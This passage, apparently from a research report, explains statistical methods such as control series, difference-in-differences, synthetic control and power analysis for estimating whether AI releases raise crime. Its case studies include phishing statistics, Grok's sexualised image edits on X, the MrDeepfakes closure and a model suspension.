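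A control series counts incidents that are reported in the same way as the crime being studied but that the new capability should barely affect. On AbuseIPDB, this could be reports of automated password guessing, which attackers had been doing with simple programs for many years. If those reports also rose by a quarter, growth in reporting would be the likely cause of both rises. If they stayed flat while reports of phishing rose, the evidence that AI caused the rise would be much stronger. Luu and Samuel write that a control series can rule out alternative explanations. Difference-in-differences and synthetic control build on this comparison.

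A dose-response check tests whether crime rises more where offenders use AI more. If AI is causing crime, crimes that depend on writing should rise more than crimes that don't, and the effect should grow as use spreads. The published estimates allow a crude version of this check. AI use grew throughout 2023, but the estimated effect shrank in the AbuseIPDB data. It grew in the Chainabuse data, but not by a statistically significant amount once the model accounted for correlation between neighbouring weeks. Better defences might have hidden a growing effect on AbuseIPDB, but testing that would require measuring the defences.

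Luu and Samuel warn in their limitations section against inferring causes, since data of this kind rarely include every other influence. They are less careful in their practical recommendations, where they treat the rise in reports as showing a pressing need to train the public about the risks of generative AI. The study is reasonable evidence that both sites received more reports from late 2022 onwards, but weak evidence that ChatGPT was the reason. It also does not measure harm, because a reported address may belong to an attack that failed.

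### Messaging scams on Reddit

Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, covered a longer period. They extracted 175,430 conversations from screenshots of scam messages that people posted in four Reddit communities between June 2020 and December 2025. Click-based scams push the recipient to open a link at once, for instance to pay a fake road toll. Reply-based scams draw the recipient into a conversation, as in romance fraud, fake job offers and messages supposedly sent to a wrong number. Reports of reply-based scams roughly doubled every year on average, while reports of click-based scams grew by 57 per cent a year.

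Reply-based scams, the kind a chatbot ought to help with most, rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT and similar tools became widely available. Lu and colleagues think it plausible that scammers combined AI with human workers, but they could not tell which messages a model had written and did not try to estimate AI's effect.

They also name phishing kits as a rival explanation. These cheap packages of ready-made fake websites and messages became easier to get over the same period, and they let people with little skill run small campaigns. The kits explain click-based scams, which need a fake website, better than they explain scams built on weeks of romantic conversation. For reply-based scams, the growth of compounds where trafficked people are forced to send scam messages may be a more serious rival explanation.

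The two kinds of scam can act as rough controls for each other, because growth in Reddit's audience should increase reports of both. They are not very good controls, because users post what they find striking or funny, and two of the four communities are for "scambaiting", in which people lead a scammer on and share the exchange. If scambaiting became more popular, reports of reply-based scams would rise even if scammers sent no more messages.

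The timing is only limited evidence that ChatGPT's launch had an effect. More than half of the conversations (98,584) date from 2025, as does the steepest rise in romance scams. Scammers may have been slow to adopt AI, or may have waited for better models. People may also have become more eager to post. The growth rates are probably too high, since the 2020 data cover only seven months and are sparse even for those. The study is still useful for choosing what to test, because it suggests that a proper time series should treat conversational scams separately.

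### The 1,265 per cent rise in phishing

The most widely repeated before-and-after figure comes from SlashNext, a company that sells protection against phishing. In a press release of 30 October 2023, it announced that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265 per cent since the last quarter of 2022 (SlashNext, 2023). Its chief executive, Patrick Harr, said that a rise of this size at the time of ChatGPT's launch was "not a coincidence", and that customers trusted the company to "fight AI with AI". Security Boulevard made the causal claim explicit in the headline of *SlashNext* (2023), which said that ChatGPT had "led to" the jump.

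An increase of 1,265 per cent means that SlashNext counted almost 14 times as many phishing emails as before. The count depends on how much phishing there was, how many messages the company examined and how well its software recognised phishing. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext's 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many emails it analysed each day. If SlashNext had examined three times as many messages and its software had caught 4.55 times as large a share of the phishing in them, its count would have risen by 1,265 per cent even if phishing had become no more common.

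SlashNext's counts do not seem to be comparable from year to year. In October 2022 the company reported more than 255 million attacks over six months, or about 1.4 million a day (SlashNext, 2022). A year later it reported an average of 31,000 a day, which would mean that phishing had fallen by 98 per cent. The company must have changed what it was counting, but it did not explain how in its press releases.

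Even an accurate count could not measure uplift in this way, because comparing two periods assumes that phishing would have stayed at its late-2022 level if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. SlashNext itself reported that phishing had already grown by 61 per cent in the year before. The starting quarter also includes ChatGPT's first month, so part of the "before" count comes from after the launch.

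Other data for the same months do not support the figure. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counts the phishing websites that its members and the public report. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* lists 1,350,037 for the last three months of 2022. The number rose by 20 per cent to a record in early 2023 and then fell to 999,956 in the third quarter, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023). The number of websites therefore fell by 26 per cent over the period in which SlashNext reported a nearly fourteenfold rise in emails. One website can serve any number of emails, so the two counts could diverge, but such a large difference needs an explanation. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 21 per cent in 2023, which is also hard to reconcile with 14 times as much phishing unless nearly all of the extra emails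 failed.

APWG's figures do not prove that ChatGPT had no effect either. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2023* (2024) attributes part of the fall to Freenom, a company that had given away web addresses and whose addresses had featured in 14 per cent of phishing attacks in past years. Freenom stopped registering free addresses in January 2023, and phishers had used up their stock by the middle of the year. Anyone fitting an interrupted time series to these counts would have to separate the effects of ChatGPT's launch and Freenom's halt, which came about six weeks apart and probably pushed the counts in opposite directions. In all of 2023, APWG counted 4,987,809 attacks, about 6 per cent more than in 2022.

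### Software flaws and the Mirai botnet

Before-and-after studies can work well when the data are good, and some of the best examples come from computer security. Antivirus programs and network sensors record attacks automatically, whether or not the victim notices, and can often identify the software flaw the attacker used. Researchers can therefore count the attacks that use a particular flaw before and after knowledge of it becomes public.

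In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) compared attacks on software flaws before and after public disclosure. They used records from 11 million computers running products of the security company Symantec, where both worked. In data from 2008 to 2011, they found 18 flaws that malicious files had exploited before disclosure. These early attacks lasted ten months on average, and most affected few computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. Of all the flaws that attackers exploited through malicious files, 42 per cent had exploits in the data within 30 days of disclosure.

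Ordinary changes in reporting could not produce a rise of several thousand times, so the upper end of that range is strong evidence of a causal effect, even without a control series. But the study measured the effect of disclosing flaws, not of publishing working attack code. All 18 flaws also had working exploits before disclosure, so other flaws might attract fewer attacks. Some attackers may also have switched from other flaws.

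*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on two groups of software flaws: those that researchers published immediately, which is called full disclosure, and those that researchers first reported to the software's maker so that it could prepare a fix. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from detection systems at 960 firms, according to the researchers' summary in the LSE Business Review.

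Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more of the firms, particularly when defenders had many other flaws to deal with, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, apparently because the publicity made firms protect themselves faster.

The length of the study therefore decides the answer. Suppose that a fully disclosed flaw attracts 60 attacks in the first month and 40 later, and that a flaw disclosed privately attracts 20 in the first month and 80 later. A study that ended after a month would conclude that full disclosure triples the number of attacks, and one that ran to the end would find no difference. Luu and Samuel's data stop eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, and the shrinking effect on AbuseIPDB could be a pattern of this kind, if AI had any effect there to begin with. (Nobody assigned the flaws to the two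 groups at random, so some of the difference between them may come from the flaws themselves.)

The release of Mirai's source code is closer to the release of an open-weight model, because its author published a complete working tool. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hacked devices that an attacker controls. It took over poorly protected cameras and routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author posted the code on a hacking forum at the end of September 2016. The network company Level 3 counted about 213,000 infected devices before the release and 493,000 by the middle of October. On 21 October, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and many large websites became unreachable for hours.

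The number of infected devices more than doubled, but Mirai had been spreading quickly before the release, so a projection of the earlier trend would attribute less of the increase to the published code. The author also released the code soon after a record-breaking attack on a journalist's website had made Mirai notorious, and that notoriety alone could have attracted imitators. The number of infected devices is also an imperfect measure of harm, because rival operators competed for the same vulnerable cameras. The number of criminals with a botnet could therefore grow much faster than the number of devices they controlled.

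These precedents are most relevant to hacking and to open weights. Mirai's author could not recall the code once others had copied it, just as a developer cannot recall published weights. The studies of disclosure found that some attackers react within weeks, so attackers who already have the skills and equipment to use a new AI model could also respond quickly to its release. If the model helps them exploit flaws, the time between a flaw's disclosure and the first attack should get shorter after the release. Security companies already collect the data needed to check this.

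The analogy is much weaker for fraud. A published flaw gives attackers one specific ability, and using it leaves a recognisable trace, whereas a language model can help with thousands of tasks, most of them legal, and a fraudulent email may look the same whoever wrote it. Attacks on a secret flaw also start near zero, so an increase is easier to detect than a moderate rise in fraud. Software makers can also repair a flaw, which helps to explain why the attacks in Mitra and Ransbotham's data ended. No comparable repair can stop victims from trusting a friendly stranger, or stop an image generator on somebody's own computer from making sexual pictures of a classmate. An early rise in those crimes might therefore last much longer than a wave of attacks on a software flaw.

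## Natural experiments with a comparison group

An interrupted time series uses the affected group's own past to predict what would have happened without a release. The prediction goes wrong if something else changes at the same time, as when FTX collapsed just before ChatGPT's launch. If the release reached some people, places or platforms and missed others, researchers can use those it missed to estimate how much would have changed anyway. An event that creates this kind of division without researchers arranging it is called a natural experiment. Governments and companies have created several by switching AI tools on or off.

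### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a company adds an image-editing feature to its app in country A and holds it back in country B. These invented figures are monthly counts of reports of sexual imagery made without consent.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (feature available) | 400 | 700 | +300 |
| Country B (feature held back) | 300 | 420 | +120 |

The estimated effect is the change in A minus the change in B, or 180 reports a month. A plain before-and-after comparison would have given 300.

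The figure of 180 is right only if A's reports would also have risen by 120 without the feature. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't test it directly, because they can't observe what would have happened in A without the feature, but they can check whether reports in the two countries moved together in earlier months. They also have to choose between assuming an equal rise in the number of reports and assuming an equal percentage rise. B's reports rose by 40 per cent, and the same percentage rise in A would have taken it to 560 instead of 520, which cuts the estimated effect to 140.

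The feature must also have no effect on reports in country B. If people in B got around the restriction and caused 50 of the reports there, B's reports would have risen by only 70 without the feature, and the effect in A was 230 reports.

With more groups and dates, researchers fit an equation:

Y_it = α_i + γ_t + β × access_it + ε_it

Y_it is the outcome for group i in period t. The term α_i captures lasting differences between groups, and γ_t captures changes that affect every group in the same period. Access is 1 when a group has the capability and 0 when it doesn't, β is the effect, and ε_it is the error.

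### Synthetic control

When no single group resembles the affected one closely enough, synthetic control builds a better match by combining several. In this invented example, the affected series is the number of posts per week in one section of a forum, and X and Y are sections that the event should not affect.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (after the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected section | 100 | 110 | 130 | 190 |
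| Section X | 40 | 50 | 100 | 120 |
| Section Y | 120 | 130 | 140 | 160 |
| 25% of X plus 75% of Y | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 |

Neither X nor Y looks much like the affected section, but the mix matches it exactly before the event. The estimated effect is 190 minus 150, or 40 posts. A computer finds the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 100 per cent. A real study needs far more than three weeks of earlier data, because with many sections to choose from, some mix will fit three points by luck.

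*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) lists the conditions the method needs. The event must affect only the chosen series. The mix must be one that tracked that series before the event and would have kept tracking it without the event. Nothing else may abruptly disrupt the series in the mix.

To judge whether a gap could be chance, researchers pretend that the event hit each comparison series in turn and repeat the analysis. For every series, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it, then rank the ratios. If the series the event actually hit has the largest ratio out of ten, the p-value is 1 in 10, which is the lowest possible with ten series, however large the effect.

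### Grok's image editing on X

The Grok chatbot's image editing on X is the clearest case of a company releasing an abusable capability and then partly withdrawing it. According to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*, X launched one-click editing in late December 2025. On 31 December X's owner, Elon Musk, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the chatbot's public account with requests to undress people in photographs.

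On 9 January, X began letting only paying users make images through that account, while the separate Grok app stayed free (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). By 15 January, the company had announced technical measures to stop all X users, including paying ones, from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the statement.

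| Period | Free users on X | Paying users on X | Grok's own app and website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December to 8 January | Open | Open | Open |
| 9 January to about 14 January | Closed | Open at first | Open |
| From 15 January | Closed | Limits on revealing edits of real people | Largely open |

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many. They conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the later images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Even if all the earlier images had been sexualised too, the number of sexualised images would still have risen by about 1.5 million.

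The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly chosen images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled up from that share. With a sample that large, chance could move the share by less than one percentage point. The two estimates differ mostly because they counted different things. The Center included men and children, and it counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear.

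Neither figure counts crimes. The Center cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the requests, or established whether anyone consented (reported in Particle News' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*). Indicator, a publication on digital deception, noticed that adult performers seeking attention had asked Grok to undress their own pictures. But in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 95 per cent of the requests examined were replies to other people's posts, so performers asking for edits of their own pictures probably account for a minority of requests.

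The switch-on was also more gradual than the nine-day totals suggest. Grok could already edit pictures, and AI Forensics, a European non-profit, says requests to undress people escalated throughout December. The Center's figures imply about 4.62 million images from 29 December to 8 January. Subtracting the newspaper's total for the last nine of those days leaves roughly 120,000 to 220,000 for 29 and 30 December, more than a third of the 311,762 in the earlier period. If the two counts are comparable, output was rising before Musk posted anything.

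Researchers therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from the new button and how much from Musk's publicity. An estimate of what X's owner caused can reasonably include his promotion of the feature, but anyone predicting what the same feature would do on another platform, without a famous owner advertising it, should expect a smaller increase.

### What happened when X restricted it

In AI Forensics' sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, 53 per cent showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10 per cent. Paying users produced 22 per cent of the images before the limit and nearly all afterwards. If those users kept making images at the same rate, total output fell by 78 per cent, and the number showing people in minimal attire fell by about 96 per cent.

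The share fell slightly before X announced its technical limits, so the company had probably already introduced some of them. But Indicator had predicted that the bikini requests would die down on their own, as viral fads do, and a before-and-after comparison counts the whole decline as an effect of the restrictions.

X could separate the two explanations using its own records. Free users lost the tool on 9 January, but paying users kept it for several more days and can serve as a comparison group. If paying users' requests also collapsed in those days, the fad was dying. If their requests held steady, the limit caused most of the drop. The analysis should group people by whether they were paying on 8 January, because the keenest abusers had a reason to subscribe the next day. It should also count requests as well as images, since a refused request shows somebody still wanted the picture.

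### From one platform to total abuse

All of these figures cover only what one account posted on one platform. Total abuse could have fallen by less, because people had other ways to make the same pictures. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not extend to Grok's app or website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, far more explicit than most of what had appeared on X. TechSpot reported on a test by The Verge in which it was still possible to edit real women into sexualised poses in Britain, where X said it had blocked such edits. People also misused rival chatbots, and X could not restrict open-weight image models.

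The Center's estimate works out at about 273,000 sexualised images a day from Grok. Cui and colleagues found nearly 600 a day on the 4chan board they studied, a known public alternative, starting on 27 January, 12 days after X's announcement. Even if displaced Grok users had made every item on that board, they would have replaced only about 0.2 per cent of Grok's daily output there.

Most people who typed a request under a stranger's photograph evidently did not move to 4chan to do the same thing. They may have moved to Grok's app or to commercial undressing apps, where outsiders can't count the results. The images counted also differ in severity, since the first number includes pictures of people in swimsuits and the 4chan items were sexually explicit. A picture that stays on somebody's phone also does different harm from one posted publicly in reply to the victim.

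The public alternatives to Grok were also too small for users switching tools to explain the surge. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. Some of Grok's users would have used a private app instead, but nobody knows how many. The episode is therefore good evidence that making a tool free, easy and public can add more than a million sexualised images to a platform in days. It does not show how many additional victims or crimes there were.

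### The country blocks

Several governments blocked Grok on their own, which in principle creates comparison groups. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, and RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, reports that Malaysia and the Philippines followed. Malaysia's block lasted from 11 to 23 January, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026). Indonesia restored access with conditions about nine days later, according to Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

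A difference-in-differences study could compare reports of image abuse in Indonesia and Malaysia, which both blocked Grok, with those in neighbouring countries. The blocks' different end dates would help, because Malaysians had Grok back for about nine days while Indonesians still did not. No published study of abuse seems to have used these blocks, and one that did would face serious problems.

X closed its free service everywhere the day before Indonesia acted and tightened the rest within a week, so for most of the period people in the comparison countries had also lost the easiest route. The countries then differed only in access to the app and website. Abuse reports come from the person in the image, who may live in a different country from the person who made it, so Indonesia's block would not stop someone in Thailand from undressing a photograph of a woman in Jakarta. Heavy news coverage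 would also make Indonesian and Malaysian victims more likely to report during the weeks when the tool was blocked. If the coverage raised reports by 20 per cent while the block cut abuse by 20 per cent, reports would fall by only 4 per cent.

Differing laws also complicate comparisons between countries. X said it was blocking edits in places where they were illegal, including Britain, so the countries with the tightest restrictions were also those where people risked prosecution. A lower rate of abuse there could come from the restrictions or from the risk of prosecution.

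### After MrDeepfakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic control to study a different kind of interruption. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down, and its operators said a critical service provider had cut it off. The researchers treated the two events as one because they happened so close together.

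They collected weekly data from November 2024 to September 2025 for 4chan and two large pornographic sites, which they call Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there. On each site, they compared the section most likely to contain AI-made images of real people with a weighted mix of sections for other kinds of pornography.

| Site and section | Average weekly gap after the event | Rank among series tested | p-value |
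|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 posts | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | +737 posts | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | +111 newly active contributors | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 posts | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +11 newly active contributors | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 posts | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
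| Website B, celebrities | −65 posts | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

The 4chan gap is large. The board averaged about 10,300 posts a week over the whole study, and when the researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 threads, 86 per cent were requests for fake sexual images of someone. But the result is statistically the weakest of the five increases, because the best significance level its test could reach was 1 in 10. A hack or some other incident also took 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the House vote, so the gap may only reflect boards recovering at different speeds.

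Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the increases as displacement, and earlier events support this interpretation. MrDeepfakes launched a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018, and *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes many of that community's members moving there. The researchers also cite a study of two large American sites for sex advertisements that closed in 2018, after which advertising on offshore sites grew.

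The researchers' data fit the displacement explanation less well than that history does. Posts on Website A began to rise above the synthetic control in mid-March, more than six weeks before MrDeepfakes closed, so the closure can't have caused the early rise. People might have anticipated the new law, as the researchers suggest, or reacted to a British deadline of 16 March for websites to assess their illegal content. When the researchers moved the start of the analysis back to that date, the average gap hardly changed (763 posts instead of 737) and stood out even more from the comparison series. This confirms that Website A grew unusually fast from March, but doesn't show why.

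The growth was also too large for displacement to explain more than part of it. MrDeepfakes had received about 48,700 posts over roughly seven years, an average of some 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many posts a week. Website A also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors in the 23 weeks after the event, compared with 1,880 people who had ever contributed to MrDeepfakes. Some people may be counted twice, because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active, and people who had only watched on MrDeepfakes may have started posting elsewhere. The researchers also describe clear net growth.

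The victims also do not match what we would expect if users had moved from MrDeepfakes. It allowed only celebrity targets, so its displaced users should have raised the number of celebrity fakes elsewhere. Website A requires its targets to be well known, which fits, but it grew too early. The 4chan board grew at the right time, but most requests there seemed to be about private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. Website B's celebrity section shrank slightly, if it changed at all.

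A simpler explanation is that AI tools were improving. Better image and video generators would increase posting in the AI sections but not in other genres, which is the same pattern the event would produce if it had an effect. The synthetic controls consist of ordinary pornography, so they can account for a site's general growth but not for growth specific to AI. A better comparison would be AI-made pornography of invented characters, which the same tools produce and the new law hardly affects.

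That weakness also means the law and the closure could have suppressed some abuse even though the totals rose, if AI posting would have grown even faster without them. The study rules out a visible collapse of activity on these three sites. It didn't track individual users between sites, so it doesn't show how many moved.

### Closing a site and withdrawing a model

Even firm proof of displacement after MrDeepfakes closed would not show that withdrawing a model is pointless. Ding and colleagues classify the technologies behind this kind of abuse by role, separating tools for creating images from channels for distributing them. Users of a closed distribution site keep their software, skills and saved images and need only a new place to post, but if a company withdraws a hosted model, its users have to find another that can do the same thing, learn it and perhaps pay for it.

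How hard it is to switch depends on the alternatives. Someone who loses access to a hosted image generator can turn to an open-weight one, but many people who typed requests to Grok had probably never installed one. Switching takes them far more effort than it takes a regular MrDeepfakes contributor to open an account on Website A. Casual users may also lose interest, whereas committed hobbyists will follow their community to a new address.

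Some services both help people create images and distribute them. MrDeepfakes had forums where people learned to make deepfakes, and the download page of a popular face-swapping program sent users there for technical help, so the site's closure also made creating images somewhat harder. Grok's account on X made and published images in one step. Restricting it removed both a tool and an audience, and a researcher could not tell from the number of public images which loss had more effect.

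### Other breaks in access

Researchers could use withdrawals and failures of other AI services as natural experiments for fraud and hacking. Removing one model while its rivals remain measures its marginal uplift over those rivals, but gives little information about uplift over a world without AI, which is the broader question people usually ask. These experiments also exist only for hosted services, so researchers can study the release of an open-weight model but not its removal.

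In spring 2023, OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority intervened. Economists have used the ban to study work. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares software developers in Italy with developers elsewhere, and warns that some Italians kept their access through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. This makes the measured effect smaller, as secret AI use in a control group does in a trial.

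A similar study of crime could compare fraud by offenders in Italy with fraud by offenders in France or Spain. Published work on the ban seems to cover only legitimate activity. The main obstacle is that victims rarely know where the fraudster lives, and much online fraud crosses borders. Counting scams against Italians would therefore be a poor measure of fraud by offenders in Italy, the group whose access changed. Offenders are also more likely than programmers to already have software that hides their location. And the ban came four months after ChatGPT's launch, when nobody in some fraud communities had yet mentioned AI.

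In May 2025 Civitai, a website where people share adapted versions of open image models, banned models designed to produce images of particular real people. Cui and colleagues found that the adapted models in circulation overwhelmingly targeted female celebrities, so the ban should have reduced fakes of celebrities more than fakes of ordinary people. Researchers could therefore use ordinary people as the comparison group.

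The timing makes the ban's effect hard to separate from the effects of other events. Civitai had changed its rules in April in anticipation of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the House then passed the Act, and MrDeepfakes, which had a celebrity-only rule, closed in early May. All of these should push celebrity fakes in the same direction as the ban. The slight fall in Website B's celebrity section could easily be chance, and any of these events could also explain it. Copies of deleted models also survive in archives, so the ban made the models harder to find but didn't remove them. Counting how many disappeared from Civitai would measure the site's compliance with its own rule, not abuse.

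**Outages.** Hosted models sometimes fail for a few hours, and offenders can't cause or predict these failures, so the timing is close to random. Researchers could compare the volume of scam messages during an outage with the volume during the same hours in other weeks. AI writes a larger share of spam than of business email compromise, so spam should drop more. This comparison needs data like Hao and colleagues' collection of intercepted emails.

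Researchers can use an outage to measure only effects that appear within hours. A spammer who saved text the day before can keep sending it, and another may just delay sending until evening, so the study should also check for a rise in messages after the outage. The estimate misses anyone who switches to a rival model for the afternoon. Outages are almost useless for studying romance scams or investment fraud, which take weeks.

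In June 2026, export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline but left the company's other models available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) uses the 19 days without Fable 5, from 12 June to 1 July, for a careful difference-in-differences study of programmers.

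Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before it was suspended and compared them with 8,908 who had used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week. While Fable 5 was unavailable, three quarters of the affected developers' proposals named Opus 4.8 instead. Access to Fable 5 raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

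Even when they had access, the developers did not use Fable 5 for all their work. They used it for 82 per cent of proposals before the suspension and 27 per cent after it. Dividing the 1.4 points by the average difference in use, about 54 percentage points, gives an effect of about 2.6 points on work done with the model, close to Hua's estimate of 2.7. Researchers could make the same correction for people who evade a ban if they knew how many did.

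Hua also ran a placebo test, comparing the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. The developers lacked the model in both periods, so the difference should be zero. The estimate was −2.6 points, which is statistically compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the main estimate. An effect as small as 1.4 points is therefore hard to distinguish from ordinary drift between the groups.

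The measure also had little room to change, because projects already accepted 93 per cent of the affected developers' proposals before Fable 5 existed, and in a sample of proposals from the study, the developers who wrote the changes almost always approved them themselves. A study of crime would need an outcome that a better model could change, such as the number of victims whose networks an attacker entered. An attacker's success rate starts much lower than 93 per cent, so a gap in coding scores like the 11-point one between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 might matter more for hacking than it did here.

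Hua's study does not cover crime. Anthropic could try to use its own records to compare accounts it later banned for hacking, separating those that had used Fable 5 from those that had used only its older models, but it would have few cases. Its study of malicious hacking covered 832 banned accounts across all its models over a year, or about 43 for every 19 days. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, too short for many offenders to come to depend on it.

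The available substitutes were also changing. DW reported that GPT-5.6 was limited to vetted partners, so some people who lost Fable 5 could not switch to OpenAI's newest model. Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 returned early to some trusted American organisations. If those organisations used it to find and fix flaws while attackers still had no access, a fall in successful attacks during that last week could come from better defence rather than weaker offence.

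## What evidence would settle a dispute over a release

Hua found no significant difference between programmers who had Fable 5 and those who had lost it, but the estimate was compatible with a small loss or a useful gain. Studies of crime often produce similarly inconclusive results. Defenders of a release take "no significant effect" to mean that it did no harm, while critics reply that the study was too weak to detect any. Researchers can judge who has the better case by calculating the study's statistical power, ideally before they collect any data.

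### What a null result is worth

Suppose that reports of some fraud average 1,000 a week, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 100. Researchers have a year of data on each side of a release and compare the two averages. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance alone shifts the difference, is

100 × √(1/52 + 1/52) ≈ 19.6 reports

At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Here that is 55 reports a week, a change of 5.5 per cent.

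This assumes that each week is independent of the last. Luu and Samuel found that about 60 per cent of one week's deviation carried over into the next. That doubles the standard error (√(1.6 ÷ 0.4) = 2) and raises the smallest change the study can reliably detect to about 11 per cent. If there were no effect, researchers who ignored the carry-over would still report a significant one about a third of the time. An interrupted time series has to estimate a trend on each side of a sudden jump, which roughly doubles the smallest jump it can reliably detect again, to 22 per cent.

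In the invented fraud example, the release raised losses by 12 per cent over what rivals' models would have caused. The comparison of averages could barely detect a rise of that size in weekly reports, and the interrupted time series would usually miss it. Waiting for more data improves detection very slowly. With the same carry-over, researchers would need about 30 years of data before the release and 30 years after it to detect a 2 per cent rise.

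Power also determines how far a null result should change anybody's mind. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose there are only two possibilities: the release raises losses by a tenth, or it has no effect. A study with a 5 per cent false positive rate finds nothing in 95 per cent of cases where there is nothing to find. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the release is harmful after a null result is

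prior × (1 − power) ÷ [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × 0.95]

where the prior is the chance a person gave it before the study. The table applies the rule to a defender who starts at 20 per cent and a critic who starts at 60 per cent.

| Belief before the study | Power | Belief after a null result | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 12% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 3% | 82% |
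| 60% | 50% | 44% | 94% |
| 60% | 90% | 14% | 96% |

After a null result from the weaker study, the defender's estimate is 12 per cent and the critic's is 44. They still disagree, though neither has made a mistake. A null result from the stronger study brings them to 3 and 14 per cent, close enough that it would resolve many of their practical disagreements.

Positive results seem more decisive, but that depends on the false positive rate really being 5 per cent. A coincidence such as the collapse of FTX can produce a "significant" effect unrelated to the release. If such coincidences raise the false positive rate to 30 per cent, a positive result from the weaker study raises the defender's probability that the release had an effect from 20 to only 29 per cent. A good comparison group can correct for these coincidences in a way that a larger sample can't.

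### Who should have to prove what

People who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about whether to release the capability. Suppose a release would bring $10 million a year in benefits and, if it is harmful, would add $100 million a year to fraud losses. Someone who gives a dollar of benefit the same weight as a dollar of loss should favour release only if the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. The defender in the table would then approve the release after a null result from the stronger study, which leaves a 3 per cent chance of harm, but not after one from the weaker study, which leaves 12 per cent. Much of the argument about the burden of proof concerns what to do when nobody has run the stronger study.

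One camp wants evidence of marginal risk before anybody restricts a model. They argue that a restriction is sure to burden people, mostly those who have done nothing wrong, while almost any useful tool might help some criminal. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, takes the open-weight threat to cybersecurity seriously but still starts from the principle that "restrictions should be the exception". He would control only the specific dangerous abilities that rigorous tests have demonstrated.

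This evidence is hardest to get for open-weight models, where a mistake would last longest. De Gregorio explains that investigators struggle to trace an attack to an open-weight model because the attacker can disable any watermark and keeps the only records. A rule that requires proof of crimes would therefore treat open models more leniently than hosted ones for a reason unrelated to how dangerous they are. His proposal partly avoids this problem because it relies on proof of what a model can do rather than what criminals have done with it.

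Others would put the burden of proof on developers when a release can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish a model's weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be controlled, with more openness for models that pass stricter tests. It recommends safety cases, structured arguments that link precise safety claims to evidence. It also warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

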